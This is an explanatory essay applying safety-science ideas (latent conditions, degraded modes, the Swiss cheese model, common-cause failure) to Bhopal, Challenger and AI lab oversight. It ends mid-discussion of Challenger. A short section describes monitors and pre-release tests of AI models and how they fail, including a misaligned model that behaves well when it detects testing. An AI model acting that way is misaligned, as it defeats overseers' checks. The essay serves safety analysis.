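# Latent conditions and degraded-mode operation: how safety-critical organizations fail under strain, and what this implies for AI labs and regulators

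## What are latent conditions and degraded modes?

Latent conditions and degraded modes are concepts from safety science, the field that studies how accidents happen in organizations that run dangerous technology. A latent condition is a weakness that designers, managers or regulators created earlier and that stays unnoticed until something exposes it. A degraded mode is continued operation after equipment, staff or safeguards have fallen below the level the system's designers assumed. Researchers developed both ideas in fields such as aviation, medicine and the chemical industry. They are also relevant to AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, and to the agencies that regulate them, because labs and regulators both rely on several imperfect checks to catch a dangerous model.

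A safety-critical organization is one whose mistakes can kill or seriously injure people, such as a city bus company. The hazard, meaning the source of possible harm, is a heavy vehicle moving through traffic. A layer of defense is any barrier, check, procedure or team meant to stop the hazard from causing harm, such as the brakes, the driver's training or the mechanic's monthly inspection. Hospitals also use several layers. *Swiss Cheese Model*, a glossary entry from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), gives the example of surgery on the wrong side of the body. To prevent this, staff mark the side on the X-ray, the surgeon signs the correct spot on meeting the patient, and the team checks the records again in the operating room. Each of these checks has gaps, which the psychologist James Reason pictured as the holes in slices of cheese.

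An active failure is an unsafe act by someone in direct contact with the system that has an immediate effect, such as a bus driver running a red light. A latent condition can exist for years without causing harm. Suppose the bus company writes an inspection checklist that leaves out the brake hoses. Nothing happens for two years, until a driver has to stop hard and a cracked hose gives way.

Now suppose that one of the company's two mechanics goes on long leave, and the buses keep running but are inspected every three months instead of every month. The company is now operating in a degraded mode. *Degraded Modes of Operations in Software Engineering*, by Chris Johnson, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, places degraded modes between normal operation and emergency. Equipment failures or staff shortages put an organization into a degraded mode, and a trigger such as one person's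 error can turn it into an emergency. Staff in a degraded mode struggle to keep up the service and improvise workarounds, which are ways to keep it going when the proper means is missing.

The bus company's safety margin determines how long it can go on like this. This margin is the spare time, staff, equipment and attention that absorb surprises before harm occurs, such as a spare bus in the depot or ten slack minutes in the timetable. A shock is a sudden event that reduces capacity without destroying the organization, such as flu keeping a third of the drivers home in the same week.

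Latent conditions and degraded modes differ mostly in who knows about them. The depot manager knows that the mechanic is away, but nobody knows about the checklist. However, people can get used to a degraded mode, and once they stop noticing it, it has the same effect as a latent condition.

### Bhopal, 1984

On the night of December 2, 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, released about 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid that evaporates easily. The plant belonged to Union Carbide India Limited, a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The official toll is 3,787 dead and more than 500,000 poisoned, according to the French Ministry for Sustainable Development's *Release of toxic gases in a pesticide plant* (2014). Other estimates of the dead range from 5,000 to 25,000.

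MIC gives off heat when it reacts with water. That night, tank 610 held about 41 tonnes of MIC and between half a tonne and a tonne of water. The MIC also contained 12% to 16% chloroform, against a limit of 0.5%, because operators had run a distillation column too hot in October and sent the product to the wrong tank. As the tank warmed, the chloroform broke down and corroded the steel, releasing iron that sped up further reactions. The temperature passed 200°C, a safety valve opened, and the gas escaped through a 33-meter stack.

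The designers had planned for this kind of trouble, first by requiring that the MIC be kept near 0°C. The Loss Prevention Bulletin's *Bhopal* (1985), a summary of Union Carbide's own investigation, reports that managers shut down the refrigeration plant in June 1984 and that the tanks then sat at 15°C to 20°C. According to Ayres and Rohatgi's *Bhopal* (1987), one of the runaway reactions goes up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C. Staff also disconnected the high-temperature alarm, which would otherwise have rung constantly. Accounts differ on why managers stopped the cooling. Ayres and Rohatgi think it was to save electricity, while a former Union Carbide employee, writing in JPT's *Bhopal*, recalls leaking pump seals and calls the shutdown a safety measure. In both accounts, nobody replaced the refrigeration with anything else.

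If gas escaped from a tank, a scrubber (a tower that washes gas with caustic soda) was meant to neutralize it, and a flare was meant to burn whatever remained. The scrubber had been on standby since October 23, when MIC production stopped. The flare was out of service, with a length of its pipe missing. A spare tank was available to take the overflow, but its gauge wrongly showed it to be a fifth full, and the operators never opened the valve to it. Tank 610 was about 70% full, above its limit of half. It had also lost the nitrogen pressure that kept contaminants out, and a workaround may have contributed to this. Macleod (2014) reports in *Impressions of Bhopal* that the pumps for moving MIC were unreliable, so staff pushed the liquid along with nitrogen diverted from the vents.

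Some of the equipment was too small even in good repair. JPT estimates that the gas came out at perhaps four or five times the rate the scrubber could handle. Water jets meant to knock down escaping gas reached 12 to 15 meters, less than half the height of the stack. Engineers disagree about the flare. Macleod thinks a working flare could have greatly reduced or even prevented the harm, whereas Ayres and Rohatgi expect that lighting it would have caused a violent explosion. There is a stronger case that the defenses that act early would have helped. Keeping the MIC cold and the tank half empty would have slowed the reaction or left less to release, and neither depended on catching the gas after it had formed.

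### The cuts before the accident

The Bhopal plant was losing about $4 million a year, and a cost-cutting program in 1983 brought layoffs, less maintenance and fewer equipment inspections. Operating shifts shrank from twelve people to six and maintenance shifts from six to two, and managers laid off 300 temporary workers, according to Ingrid Eckerman in the *Asian-Pacific Newsletter on Occupational Health and Safety* (2006). Operators in the MIC unit had once needed a science degree or an engineering diploma. Later, workers from other units took charge of a post after 14 days of training. *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (Broughton, 2005) reports that in July 1984 the company told the plant's managers to close it and prepare it for sale. Days before the accident, managers abolished the post of maintenance supervisor on the second and third shifts.

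Government inspection was also weak. The state of Madhya Pradesh had 15 factory inspectors for 8,000 factories, and each had to visit more than 400 plants a year by public transport. Union Carbide's own experts visited in 1982 and found leaking valves and workers who washed out filters without first sealing off the connected pipes. The plant's manager later told a newspaper that his staff had dealt with every point the experts raised. Ayres and Rohatgi consider that claim much too optimistic.

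### The night of the accident

Late in the evening a worker began to flush clogged pipes with water. Procedure called for a slip blind, a metal sheet that seals off the rest of the system. Nobody inserted one, and the day's maintenance sheet did not include the step. The visiting experts had criticized the practice of flushing pipes without a slip blind two years before.

The shift changed at 10:45 p.m. Between 10:20 and 11:00, the pressure in tank 610 rose from 1.1 to 1.7 bar. The new operator took no action. He had some excuse, because the reading was inside the permitted range, the gauges were often wrong, and he may not have known the earlier figure. At about 11:30, workers felt their eyes sting and looked for a leak. One of them reported a drip to the supervisor, who decided to deal with it after the tea break. According to Eckerman, the supervisor was convinced there could be no leak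 because production had stopped.

Soon after midnight the tank was rumbling and its concrete cover had cracked. Staff tried to start the scrubber pumps, but the meter showed no flow, and they could not tell whether the pumps or the meter had failed. The siren sounded at 12:50 a.m. Five minutes later, as plant procedures required, staff switched off the part that people outside could hear, and it stayed off until 2:30. Many people who lived nearby would have survived if they had breathed through a wet cloth, but nobody had told them this.

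The table sorts these items.

| What was wrong | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scrubber too small, water jets too low | Latent condition | Built into the design, unnoticed until a large release |
| Too few factory inspectors | Latent condition | A weakness in regulation, years old |
| Chloroform in tank 610 | Latent condition | In the tank since October, and nobody had tested for it |
| Procedure for silencing the outside siren | Latent condition | Harmless in every small leak |
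| Refrigeration off, temperature alarm disconnected | Degraded mode | The plant went on storing MIC for six months without them |
| Scrubber on standby, flare out of service | Degraded mode | MIC stayed on site after staff had stood them down |
| Tank 610 too full and without nitrogen pressure | Degraded mode | Storage continued outside the operating rules |
| Smaller shifts, shorter training | Degraded mode | The same hazard with half the operators |
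| Pipes flushed without a slip blind | Active failure | On the most common account, it let the water in |
| Rising pressure ignored, leak report put off | Active failure | Cost the staff more than an hour of warning |

These failures don't fit the table's classes as neatly as they appear to. Leaving out the slip blind was an active failure, but a crew with a maintenance supervisor might have caught it, and management might have ended the habit of omitting it by acting on the 1982 findings. The refrigeration shutdown could belong to either of the first two classes. Everyone in the unit could know that the refrigeration was off, yet they seem to have lost sight of what that meant once production had stopped and the MIC was only being stored.

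### The dispute over sabotage

Union Carbide gave a different explanation of how the water got in. Its March 1985 report left open whether the water had come from the pipe washing or someone had added it to the tank, by accident or on purpose. By the end of that year the company had "all but ruled out anything but a deliberate act", its vice president for safety said in the Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians*. On this theory, a disgruntled worker removed a pressure gauge and connected a hose in its place.

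The washing theory faces serious physical objections. The water would have had to climb about 7 meters and travel some 150 meters through valves that should have been closed, and investigators who drilled into the pipe two months later found it dry. The former employee writing in JPT, drawing on Kalelkar's *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents* (1988), considers the route impossible at the available water pressure.

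Macleod replies that nobody knows which valves were open and that the hot, pressurized gas could have cleared the pipe. The evidence for a saboteur is circumstantial, and everyone who was on shift disputes it. Tank 610 had also failed to hold pressure in the days before the accident, which suggests it already had a leak that could let water in. Macleod adds that water may have seeped in over six weeks, or that a worker may have mistaken a water hose for a nitrogen hose.

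A finding of sabotage would have helped Union Carbide against claims worth billions of dollars, while the Indian government, which was suing on behalf of the victims, wanted to show that the plant's design was defective. The government kept outside investigators away from the site and from key witnesses, some of whom gave their first interviews more than a year later. How the water got in will probably never be settled.

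If someone connected a hose on purpose, only the trigger in the table changes, from the flushing to a deliberate act. Even the JPT author, who believes it was sabotage, counts every other safeguard as bypassed, out of service or ineffective. He suspects that different people made those decisions at different times, each trusting the remaining safeguards, and that perhaps no single person knew that all of them were gone.

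### The same questions for an AI lab

One hazard for an AI lab is a misaligned model, which pursues aims its developers did not intend. Before releasing a new model, staff study how it behaves in staged situations where it could lie, cheat or take access it does not need. Some labs also examine its internal computations for signs of a hidden aim. Once the model is in use, automated monitors scan its actions, and often its written reasoning, and pass anything suspicious to a person. Outside reviewers, including government institutes and independent testing groups, check the lab's results or run their own tests. All of these checks can fail. A model may behave well because it can tell it is being tested, the people who follow up alerts can fall behind, and outside reviewers depend on the lab for access and time.

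Lack of money does not explain every failure at Bhopal, because the scrubber was too small from the day it was built. But years of financial losses reduced staffing, maintenance and training together, and nearly every safeguard depended on those. Engineers call the failure of several layers of defense for one shared reason a common-cause failure. AHRQ gives a smaller example, in which hurry alone during an emergency operation can defeat the X-ray label, the surgeon's signature and the check of the records. Bhopal is one accident, chosen for its severity, and its strain built up over years without a sudden shock, so it cannot settle whether strain generally weakens many defenses at once.

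The other question is whether a lab's defenses, if strain did weaken them in this way, would let a misaligned model through unnoticed. Workers at Bhopal had about an hour's warning before the safety valve opened because MIC stings the eyes, but a misaligned model that behaves well whenever someone is looking might give no warning.

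## How does harm get through several layers of defense?

In James Reason's model of accidents, harm gets through when every layer of defense has a weakness at the same moment, and most of those weaknesses existed long before the accident. Reason worked on the model for more than ten years, and its famous picture, a row of cheese slices, came last. The earlier versions show that one decision by senior managers can weaken many layers together, which the picture leaves out.

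### Resident pathogens

Reason, a professor at the University of Manchester who died in 2025, first studied small everyday slips. In the early 1970s he spooned cat food into a teapot while his cat howled to be fed, a story that Flight Safety Australia's *This man may have saved your life* retells from his autobiography. He noticed that he had mixed up two similar tasks he was doing at once, so the slip was not random. In the 1980s a run of disasters, including Bhopal and, in 1986, the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, turned his attention from individuals to organizations.

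*Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces the model's first diagram to 1987, when Reason was writing *Human Error*. John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer who was staying with him, drew some overlapping planes on a napkin one evening in a pub. Reason added holes to them. The planes came from defense in depth, the nuclear industry's practice of placing several barriers between a reactor and the public so that no single failure can cause a disaster.

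*The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems* (Reason, 1990), published the same year as the book, describes the model as five planes. Senior decision makers set goals and divide up money, staff and time. Line managers turn those decisions into training, maintenance and schedules. These shape the preconditions for work, such as the state of the equipment and how alert people are. The fourth plane is the work itself, and the fifth is the defenses.

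A bad decision at the bus company could affect all five planes. The directors cut the maintenance budget, the depot manager cancels the brake course for new mechanics, and an untrained mechanic, working in a hurry, fits a hose badly. Nobody has time to check the job. Only the fifth plane contains layers of defense in the sense used here, while the other four show where the holes in those layers come from.

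Reason used the term "latent failures" for the weaknesses that such decisions leave behind. He compared them to resident pathogens, germs that live in a healthy body and cause disease only in combination with something else, such as stress or a toxin. On this view, an accident becomes more likely as latent failures accumulate, and people at the top of an organization can create more of these failures than people at the bottom. A simple system has fewer latent failures than a complex one, but it also has fewer defenses, so it takes fewer failures to cause an accident.

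The comparison also led Reason to think that safety staff would achieve more by looking for latent failures than by trying to prevent each unsafe act. Nobody can foresee every trigger. The night before Challenger's launch was unusually cold. At the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987, a high tide and an unsuitable dock left the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* low at the bow, and its overworked crew sailed with the bow doors open. But an investigator with enough access and knowledge of the system can find the latent failures in advance. A poor training program can lead to hundreds of different errors, many of them bizarre, and improving the program prevents a whole class of them.

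Reason's evidence came from nuclear power. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, had analyzed 180 reports of significant events from 1983 and 1984 and identified 387 root causes. Human performance problems made up 52% of these and design faults 33%. Reason concluded that only about 8% of all the causes had begun with the operators, and he traced most of the rest to maintenance or management. The 8% figure depends on how the causes are sorted. It matches the share for failure to follow procedures alone, which made up 16% of the human performance problems. Adding miscommunication and lack of knowledge or training would raise it to only about 21%, although Reason would attribute poor training to managers.

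### Latent conditions

Reason changed the model as he read more accident reports. A 1993 version adds a path by which managers' decisions weaken the defenses directly, without any unsafe act by front-line staff. Challenger was one of the cases behind this change. Hopkins (2023), in *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, adds Columbia, the shuttle lost in 2003. Both accidents resulted from decisions managers made before launch, and no unsafe act by either crew contributed to them.

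Reason also changed his terminology, from "latent failures" in 1990 to "latent errors" in 1993, and had settled on "latent conditions" by the time of his 1997 book, *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents*. Larouzee and Le Coze learned from an interview with Wreathall that he had recommended the last term because a decision can create a weakness without being an error.

Suppose the bus company buys forty buses of a single model so that its mechanics need only one set of spare parts. The decision is sensible, but one fault in the brake design would now affect the whole fleet. Because nobody made a mistake, an investigator searching for latent failures may pass over the purchase, whereas a search for latent conditions has to include decisions that still look right.

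The 1997 book contains two diagrams. One shows only a row of defenses and their holes. The other adds a triangle beneath the row that links each hole to unsafe acts, local workplace conditions and the organization as a whole. The simpler diagram became better known, and Hopkins thinks this is probably because it looks more like sliced cheese.

### Holes that open, close and move

Rob Lee, then head of Australia's Bureau of Air Safety Investigation, suggested the comparison with Swiss cheese in the early 1990s. It reached doctors when Reason explained a simplified model in *Human error* (2000), published in the British Medical Journal.

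In the Swiss cheese model, each slice is a layer of defense. Its holes continually open, close and move, and harm gets through only when the holes in many slices line up for a moment. Active failures usually open holes for a short time. If a nurse misreads a label, for example, the hole closes when a colleague notices. Latent conditions can make errors more likely, for example through understaffing, fatigue or time pressure, and they can leave lasting holes, such as an alarm that nobody trusts or a procedure that nobody can follow. At Bhopal, smaller shift crews made errors more likely, and unreliable gauges left a lasting hole.

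Reason compared active failures to mosquitoes and latent conditions to the swamps where mosquitoes breed. People can swat the mosquitoes one at a time, but more keep coming, so it is better to build stronger defenses and drain the swamps.

The 1990 diagram and the 1997 triangle both show how the effects of decisions pass from the top of an organization down to its defenses. The simplified Swiss cheese picture leaves this out. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, tested how professionals interpreted the picture. He surveyed 85 people, most of them in health care policy and quality management, who considered themselves quite or very familiar with the model. Looking at the picture without its labels, they judged about two-thirds of his statements correctly, compared with the half expected from guessing. Only 31% recognized an active failure as one of the holes. To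 make care safer, 89% would plug a hole but only 32% would add a slice.

The respondents were volunteers and Perneger had not validated his questionnaire, so the exact percentages mean little. But people who believe they know the model evidently disagree about what it means. Perneger's own summary describes the holes as opening and closing at random and lining up by chance, while Reason's article describes them only as moving. Whether the holes move at random largely determines how safe several layers are.

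### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose, for illustration, that an organization has five layers of defense and each one misses 10% of hazards. If the misses are independent, meaning that a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more likely, the chance that all five miss the same hazard is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that strain, such as a staff shortage, makes every layer miss 30% of hazards. Each layer now misses three times as many as before, but the chance that all five miss the same hazard is 243 times as high (3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3), so about 1 hazard in 400 gets through.

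Most organizations are under strain only some of the time. If this one is under strain for a tenth of the year, each layer misses 12% on average (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 30%). An auditor who measured the layers separately would find 12% for each, multiply the five figures together, and conclude that 1 hazard in 40,000 gets through. The true rate is

0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.00243 ≈ 0.00025

or about 1 in 4,000. The auditor's estimate is too low by a factor of ten, and about 96% of the hazards that get through do so during the strained tenth of the year.

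The error arises entirely because the layers' bad spells tend to coincide. If each layer still had bad spells for a tenth of the year, but independently of the others, the layers would be just as weak overall and the auditor's figure of 1 in 40,000 would be correct. The error grows with the number of layers.

| Layers | Rate the averages suggest | True rate | True rate is higher by | Share from strained periods |
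|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 69 | 1 in 56 | 1.25 times | 50% |
| 3 | 1 in 580 | 1 in 280 | 2.1 times | 75% |
| 4 | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 1,100 | 4.3 times | 90% |
| 5 | 1 in 40,000 | 1 in 4,000 | 10 times | 96% |

An extra layer therefore helps less than it appears to. A fifth layer cuts the rate at which harm gets through by a factor of about 3.6, rather than the factor of more than eight expected from the averages, because most of the danger comes when the new layer is weak too.

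The example probably understates the risk because it makes two favorable assumptions. It assumes that the layers miss hazards independently even during a strained period, although two tired checkers may well overlook the same thing. It also assumes that hazards arrive at a steady rate, whereas Reason expects understaffing and time pressure to produce more errors for the layers to catch.

### Common-cause failure

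When strain weakens every layer at once, engineers call it common-cause failure, which they have studied since the 1970s. The nuclear industry led this work, and *Procedures for Treating Common Cause Failures in Safety and Reliability Studies* (Mosleh, Fleming and colleagues, 1989) is one of its manuals.

In their university slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen divide the shared cause into two parts. The root cause is what goes wrong, and the coupling factor is what exposes all the affected items to it, such as a shared design, software, staff, procedures or location. Two pressure sensors may both miss a dangerous rise because someone calibrated both wrongly, or because solids have plugged the pipe connection they share. Some common causes affect every item at once, while others, such as heat or vibration, wear the items down gradually. The cuts at Bhopal weakened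 the plant's defenses gradually, and the coupling factor was the budget those defenses shared.

Operators can also disable several defenses in pursuit of a single goal. At Chernobyl, the test plan required them to switch off the emergency cooling system. As the reactor became unstable, they improvised to keep the test going and disabled the reactor's remaining defenses one after another. Reason notes a significant number of accidents in which operators disabled defenses to pursue goals that seemed sensible or necessary at the time.

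Software is an extreme case, because identical copies of a program contain identical faults. If an AI lab ran its monitor and its code reviewer on the same model, both would share that model's faults. Methods for aligning AI models may also share weaknesses.

The usual way to put a number on common causes is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It divides the rate at which a device fails, λ (the Greek letter lambda), into two parts:

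λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β (beta) is the fraction of a device's failures whose causes disable all similar devices together. If β is 10%, nine failures in ten affect only one device, and a second device of the same kind protects against them. The tenth disables every copy, so β limits how much safety an organization can gain by adding more. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method for the Analysis* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the beta factor method to software in digital control systems.

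Engineers estimate β from failure records where they have them, and otherwise from expert judgment or checklists. The checklist in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions and gives values between 1% and 10% for sensors and for the devices that carry out the safety action. An older checklist, which Humphreys proposed in 1987, gives values from about 0.1% for the best arrangements to 30% for the worst. It weights operating procedures more heavily than any other item, including the physical separation of the devices. Rausand and Lundteigen report the criticism that the scores in IEC 61508 seem arbitrary and are unexplained. The model is also crude, because a real common cause may disable only some of the devices.

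For these reasons, the percentages do not apply to the checks inside a hospital or an AI lab, which are not copies of one device. The distinction between root cause and coupling factor still applies. A surgeon's signature and a records review share no hardware, but the same rushed team may be responsible for both.

### Hidden failures and skipped tests

Many safeguards stand idle until an emergency. If a fire pump breaks down, nobody will know until someone tests it or a fire starts. The share of time the pump spends broken depends on how often it fails (λ) and the time between tests (τ).

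The chance that the pump fails between one test and the next is about λτ. The failure is equally likely to come at any point in the interval, so by the time a test reveals it, the pump has on average been useless for half the interval. The average share of time for which the pump is unavailable is therefore about

λτ / 2

This approximation works when λτ is small, every test finds every fault, and repairs are quick. If a pump fails once in 50 years on average and staff test it every year, it is unavailable 1% of the time. If they skip every other test, that rises to 2%. The pump fails no more often than before, the plant runs as usual, and maintenance costs less. A skipped test also produces no fault report, so the maintenance records can look better while the protection gets worse.

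With two pumps, either of which can do the whole job, the average share of time with no working pump is about

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers common causes. For the pumps above, with yearly tests and no common causes, the result is about 1 in 7,500. With a β of 10%, it rises to about 1 in 900, and common causes make up nine-tenths of that. A third pump would greatly reduce the first term but not change the second, whereas more frequent tests would reduce both.

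The 3 in the denominator of the first term is also an effect of timing. Multiplying the two pumps' averages would put a 4 there and make the term too small, because both pumps are most likely to be broken at the same time of year, just before the test.

Skipped tests matter most when they affect many safeguards. When its mechanic went on leave, the bus company switched from monthly to quarterly inspections. If five independent standby safeguards went through the same change, each would be unavailable three times as often, and the chance of finding all five broken would be about 243 times as high. This could happen even if the faults had unrelated causes, because one mechanic's absence would delay the discovery of all of them.

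The same reasoning applies to safeguards made up of people and plans. An evacuation plan may depend on a phone list that has been wrong for a year, and a drill would reveal the error.

### Criticism of the model

Researchers began to criticize the model in the 2000s, mostly with the cheese picture of 2000 in mind. Erik Hollnagel, a founder of resilience engineering, classed it as "complex linear". He argued that it adds latent conditions and unsafe acts together in a sequence, while in real organizations causes and effects influence each other. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, called it another version of the domino model, which H. W. Heinrich published in 1931. Heinrich's five dominoes are a worker's background, a personal fault, an unsafe act or hazard, the accident and the injury, and each knocks over the next. *A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* still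 classes both models as chains of events.

Hopkins replies that the domino and Swiss cheese models use opposite ideas of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient for the accident, because the others then follow. A hole in one slice of cheese is only necessary, since the accident would not have happened without it but the next slice normally stops the hazard. Hopkins is right that this distinguishes the models, though it can be hard to show that a particular hole was necessary, as with the flare at Bhopal.

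His distinction does not answer Hollnagel, however. The cheese picture cannot show how a long run without accidents leads managers to cut maintenance, or how the resulting breakdowns leave even less time for it. Larouzee and Le Coze note that Reason published a version in 1995 with two-way arrows between the organization, the workplace and the defenses, but they know of no later publication that used it. The model that practitioners adopted has no feedback, which makes it a poor tool for studying drift, the movement toward danger through small steps that each seemed reasonable.

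Leveson also objects that the model assumes independent barriers. Hopkins concedes that real barriers often depend on one another, sometimes so completely that when one fails, they all fail, but he does not consider this a fault of the model. He argues that major accidents rarely result from extraordinary bad luck and happen because barriers that should have been in place were missing, often because of a few causes in the organization. This agrees with the arithmetic of strained periods. Leveson's objection still applies to the picture, since someone who has seen only the slices has no reason to ask what connects them.

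Larouzee and Le Coze suspect that some criticism has commercial motives, because rival methods compete for the same consulting work. Reason and Wreathall ran a consulting firm themselves, so the suspicion applies to both sides and does not help decide who is right.

Other critics complain that the picture gives investigators no rule for deciding what counts as a slice or a hole, and doesn't explain how a weakness in management turns into one on the shop floor. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann made this complaint in 2000 and offered a detailed classification of human error in aviation as a remedy. Larouzee and Le Coze defend the vagueness because it lets people from different professions discuss an accident over the same simple picture, and a more exact model would be harder to use. Perneger's survey weakens this defense, since people may use the same picture without noticing that they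 mean different things by it. Even *Hot cheese*, which proposes a more realistic version, notes that use of the original is growing because it is clear and easy to remember.

A more serious problem is that the model fits any accident in hindsight. Every organization has weaknesses, so an investigator who looks for them after a disaster will find some, and a longer investigation will find more. Reason admitted that no experiment could refute the model. Larouzee and Le Coze quote him as saying he never intended it as a scientific model in that sense, in *Revisiting the Swiss Cheese Model of Accidents*, a 2006 report he wrote with Hollnagel and Jean Pariès for the European air traffic agency Eurocontrol. Elsewhere he argued that practical usefulness matters more.

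Hopkins considers hindsight an advantage for preventing accidents, since investigators can see what the people involved could not. He grants that it distorts judgments of blame, because the danger looks obvious after an accident. This is a fair defense of learning from a single accident, but it does not show that the weaknesses investigators find make accidents more likely. Organizations that had no accident may have the same weaknesses.

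Reason had set a stricter test in 1990, when he wrote that the comparison with pathogens would fail if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. He said it needed a general set of indicators and proof that they are linked to accidents in many kinds of system. He worked toward such indicators in Tripod, a project Shell funded from the late 1980s, which drew up a list of general failure types for companies to check. The model cannot show whether strained organizations have more accidents, which requires studies that compare many organizations.

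Critics also disagree about who gets blamed under the model. Sidney Dekker argues that it attaches moral labels such as "violation" to the people who operate the system. Mark Young and colleagues made the opposite complaint in 2004, warning that investigators who apply the model rigidly can start a witch-hunt for managers, even where the main cause was an ordinary mistake at the controls. Reason had already written in his 1997 book that "the pendulum may have swung too far" toward causes remote from the accident in time and place.

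The term "latent condition" answers part of this complaint because it includes decisions that were reasonable when managers made them. Reason also thought that even the best-run organizations would inevitably make some bad decisions, and that it was more useful to detect and repair the effects than to try to prevent them all. This leaves open how far back an investigation should go. A manager may have cut maintenance because the owner demanded savings, and the owner may have demanded them because the market was falling. Hopkins suggests concentrating on causes that someone can control. At Bhopal, those would include managers leaving the refrigeration off and the state government employing too few factory inspectors, but not poor pesticide sales.

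## Why do organizations lose their safety margin, and what lets some adapt?

Organizations lose their safety margin mainly because they pay for it every day, while the accidents it prevents are rare. The bus company pays for its spare bus every month, but nobody can point to a crash that the spare prevented. Reason's model describes how harm gets through weakened defenses but explains less about how they weaken. Other researchers have studied that process since the 1970s. They agree that it is gradual and hard to see from inside, but disagree about whether a well-run organization can stop it.

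### The incubation period

The British sociologist Barry Turner gave an early and detailed account in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He read the official inquiries into British accidents over an 11-year period and compared what people had believed about their hazards with what was actually happening. The two often diverged for years before the accident, a period Turner called the incubation period.

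*Barry Turner*, a retrospective on his work, describes how disasters develop in stages. An organization starts with accepted beliefs about its hazards and precautions to match. During an incubation period, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate, and people miss or misread them. A precipitating event then exposes the gaps in the defenses, and disaster follows immediately. After the rescue, people revise their beliefs and rules.

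One of Turner's cases was Aberfan, a Welsh mining village where a heap of coal waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school. But mine safety staff concentrated on underground accidents, and no law covered the stability of waste heaps.

Turner gave four reasons why people miss such events. Rigid beliefs lead them to dismiss complaints from outsiders, or to work on one problem while a larger one grows. Information gets lost in complicated situations. Safety rules go out of date, so nobody registers a violation. And people are reluctant to expect the worst. The supervisor at Bhopal who was sure that nothing could leak while production was stopped held a rigid belief.

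Turner also observed that organizations coordinate their work partly by getting decision makers to neglect the same considerations. Checkers in separate departments may therefore overlook the same problems. A shared belief can be the coupling factor in a common-cause failure even if the checks share no staff, equipment or budget.

Turner's evidence has the same hindsight problem as Reason's model. He studied only organizations that had accidents, so his cases cannot show how often incubation ends in disaster.

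### Pressure toward an unseen boundary

Turner explained why people fail to notice danger, and the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen explained why their work moves toward it. His *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) pictures an organization's way of working as a point moving inside a space with three boundaries. The organization goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, gives its staff more work than they can bear if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third.

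Managers push the point away from bankruptcy by demanding efficiency, and staff push it away from overload by finding easier ways to work. Both pressures move it toward the accident boundary, even if nobody chooses danger. Conditions at work vary from day to day, so people constantly try small changes and keep the ones that save money or effort. A bus driver who skips the walk around the vehicle before leaving the depot gains five minutes that morning and sees no effect from the lost protection.

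Having several layers of defense makes the boundary harder to see. When one person breaches one layer, the others still prevent an accident. How far each person can safely go therefore depends on what other people have done to the other layers, which that person usually cannot know. Rasmussen found this pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster. The shipyard had added heavy equipment, truck companies overloaded their vehicles, and the ferry company carried too many passengers, all of which reduced the ship's stability. Other managers had moved the ship to a port with an unsuitable dock and pressed the crew to leave on time. Each was trying to save money or time, and none could see the state of all the defenses.

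Rasmussen concluded that defenses in depth are likely to decay systematically when cost pressure dominates. He thought the court reports on Bhopal, Chernobyl, Zeebrugge and the 1974 explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in England showed this decay, not a coincidence of independent failures. Like Reason, he therefore thought that fixing only the error that triggered an accident would achieve little.

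On Rasmussen's account, the usual remedies also have limits. A safety campaign counters the pressures of cost and workload only while someone keeps it going. People tend to use up a wider margin, as when drivers with better brakes drive faster. Rasmussen preferred to make the accident boundary visible and let people practice working near it. That is easier in a flight simulator than in an organization whose boundary depends on decisions in several departments.

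*Going solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) explains how an agreed safety limit moves. Only an accident shows for certain where the accident boundary lies, so people agree on a more cautious limit and try to stay inside it. When they cross it, under pressure or by mistake, and nothing bad follows, the limit creeps outward. For example, the bus company's monthly inspection slips to five weeks without harm, and the next manager treats five weeks as the standard. A publicized accident moves the limit sharply back, and then it starts to creep outward again.

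### Challenger and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced such a limit through years of engineering documents in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Two rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of the booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through it.

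The designers of the space shuttle's booster rockets had not expected hot gas to damage the O-rings that sealed the joints. In November 1981, after the second shuttle flight, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They accepted the risk because their tests and calculations led them to conclude that a ring could lose considerably more material and still seal, and they counted the joint's other ring as a backup. Damage appeared again on later flights, but the shuttles returned safely, and engineers began to treat erosion within the range they had seen before as expected. Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its original standard as normal.

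In January 1985 a shuttle launched with its O-rings at 53°F (12°C), the coldest launch yet, and had the worst gas leak past the rings of any flight so far. A year later the forecast for Challenger's launch was below freezing. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, recommended waiting until it was at least 53°F. Their evidence was incomplete, and NASA managers challenged it because gas had also leaked past the rings on a flight at 75°F. Thiokol's managers then withdrew the recommendation.

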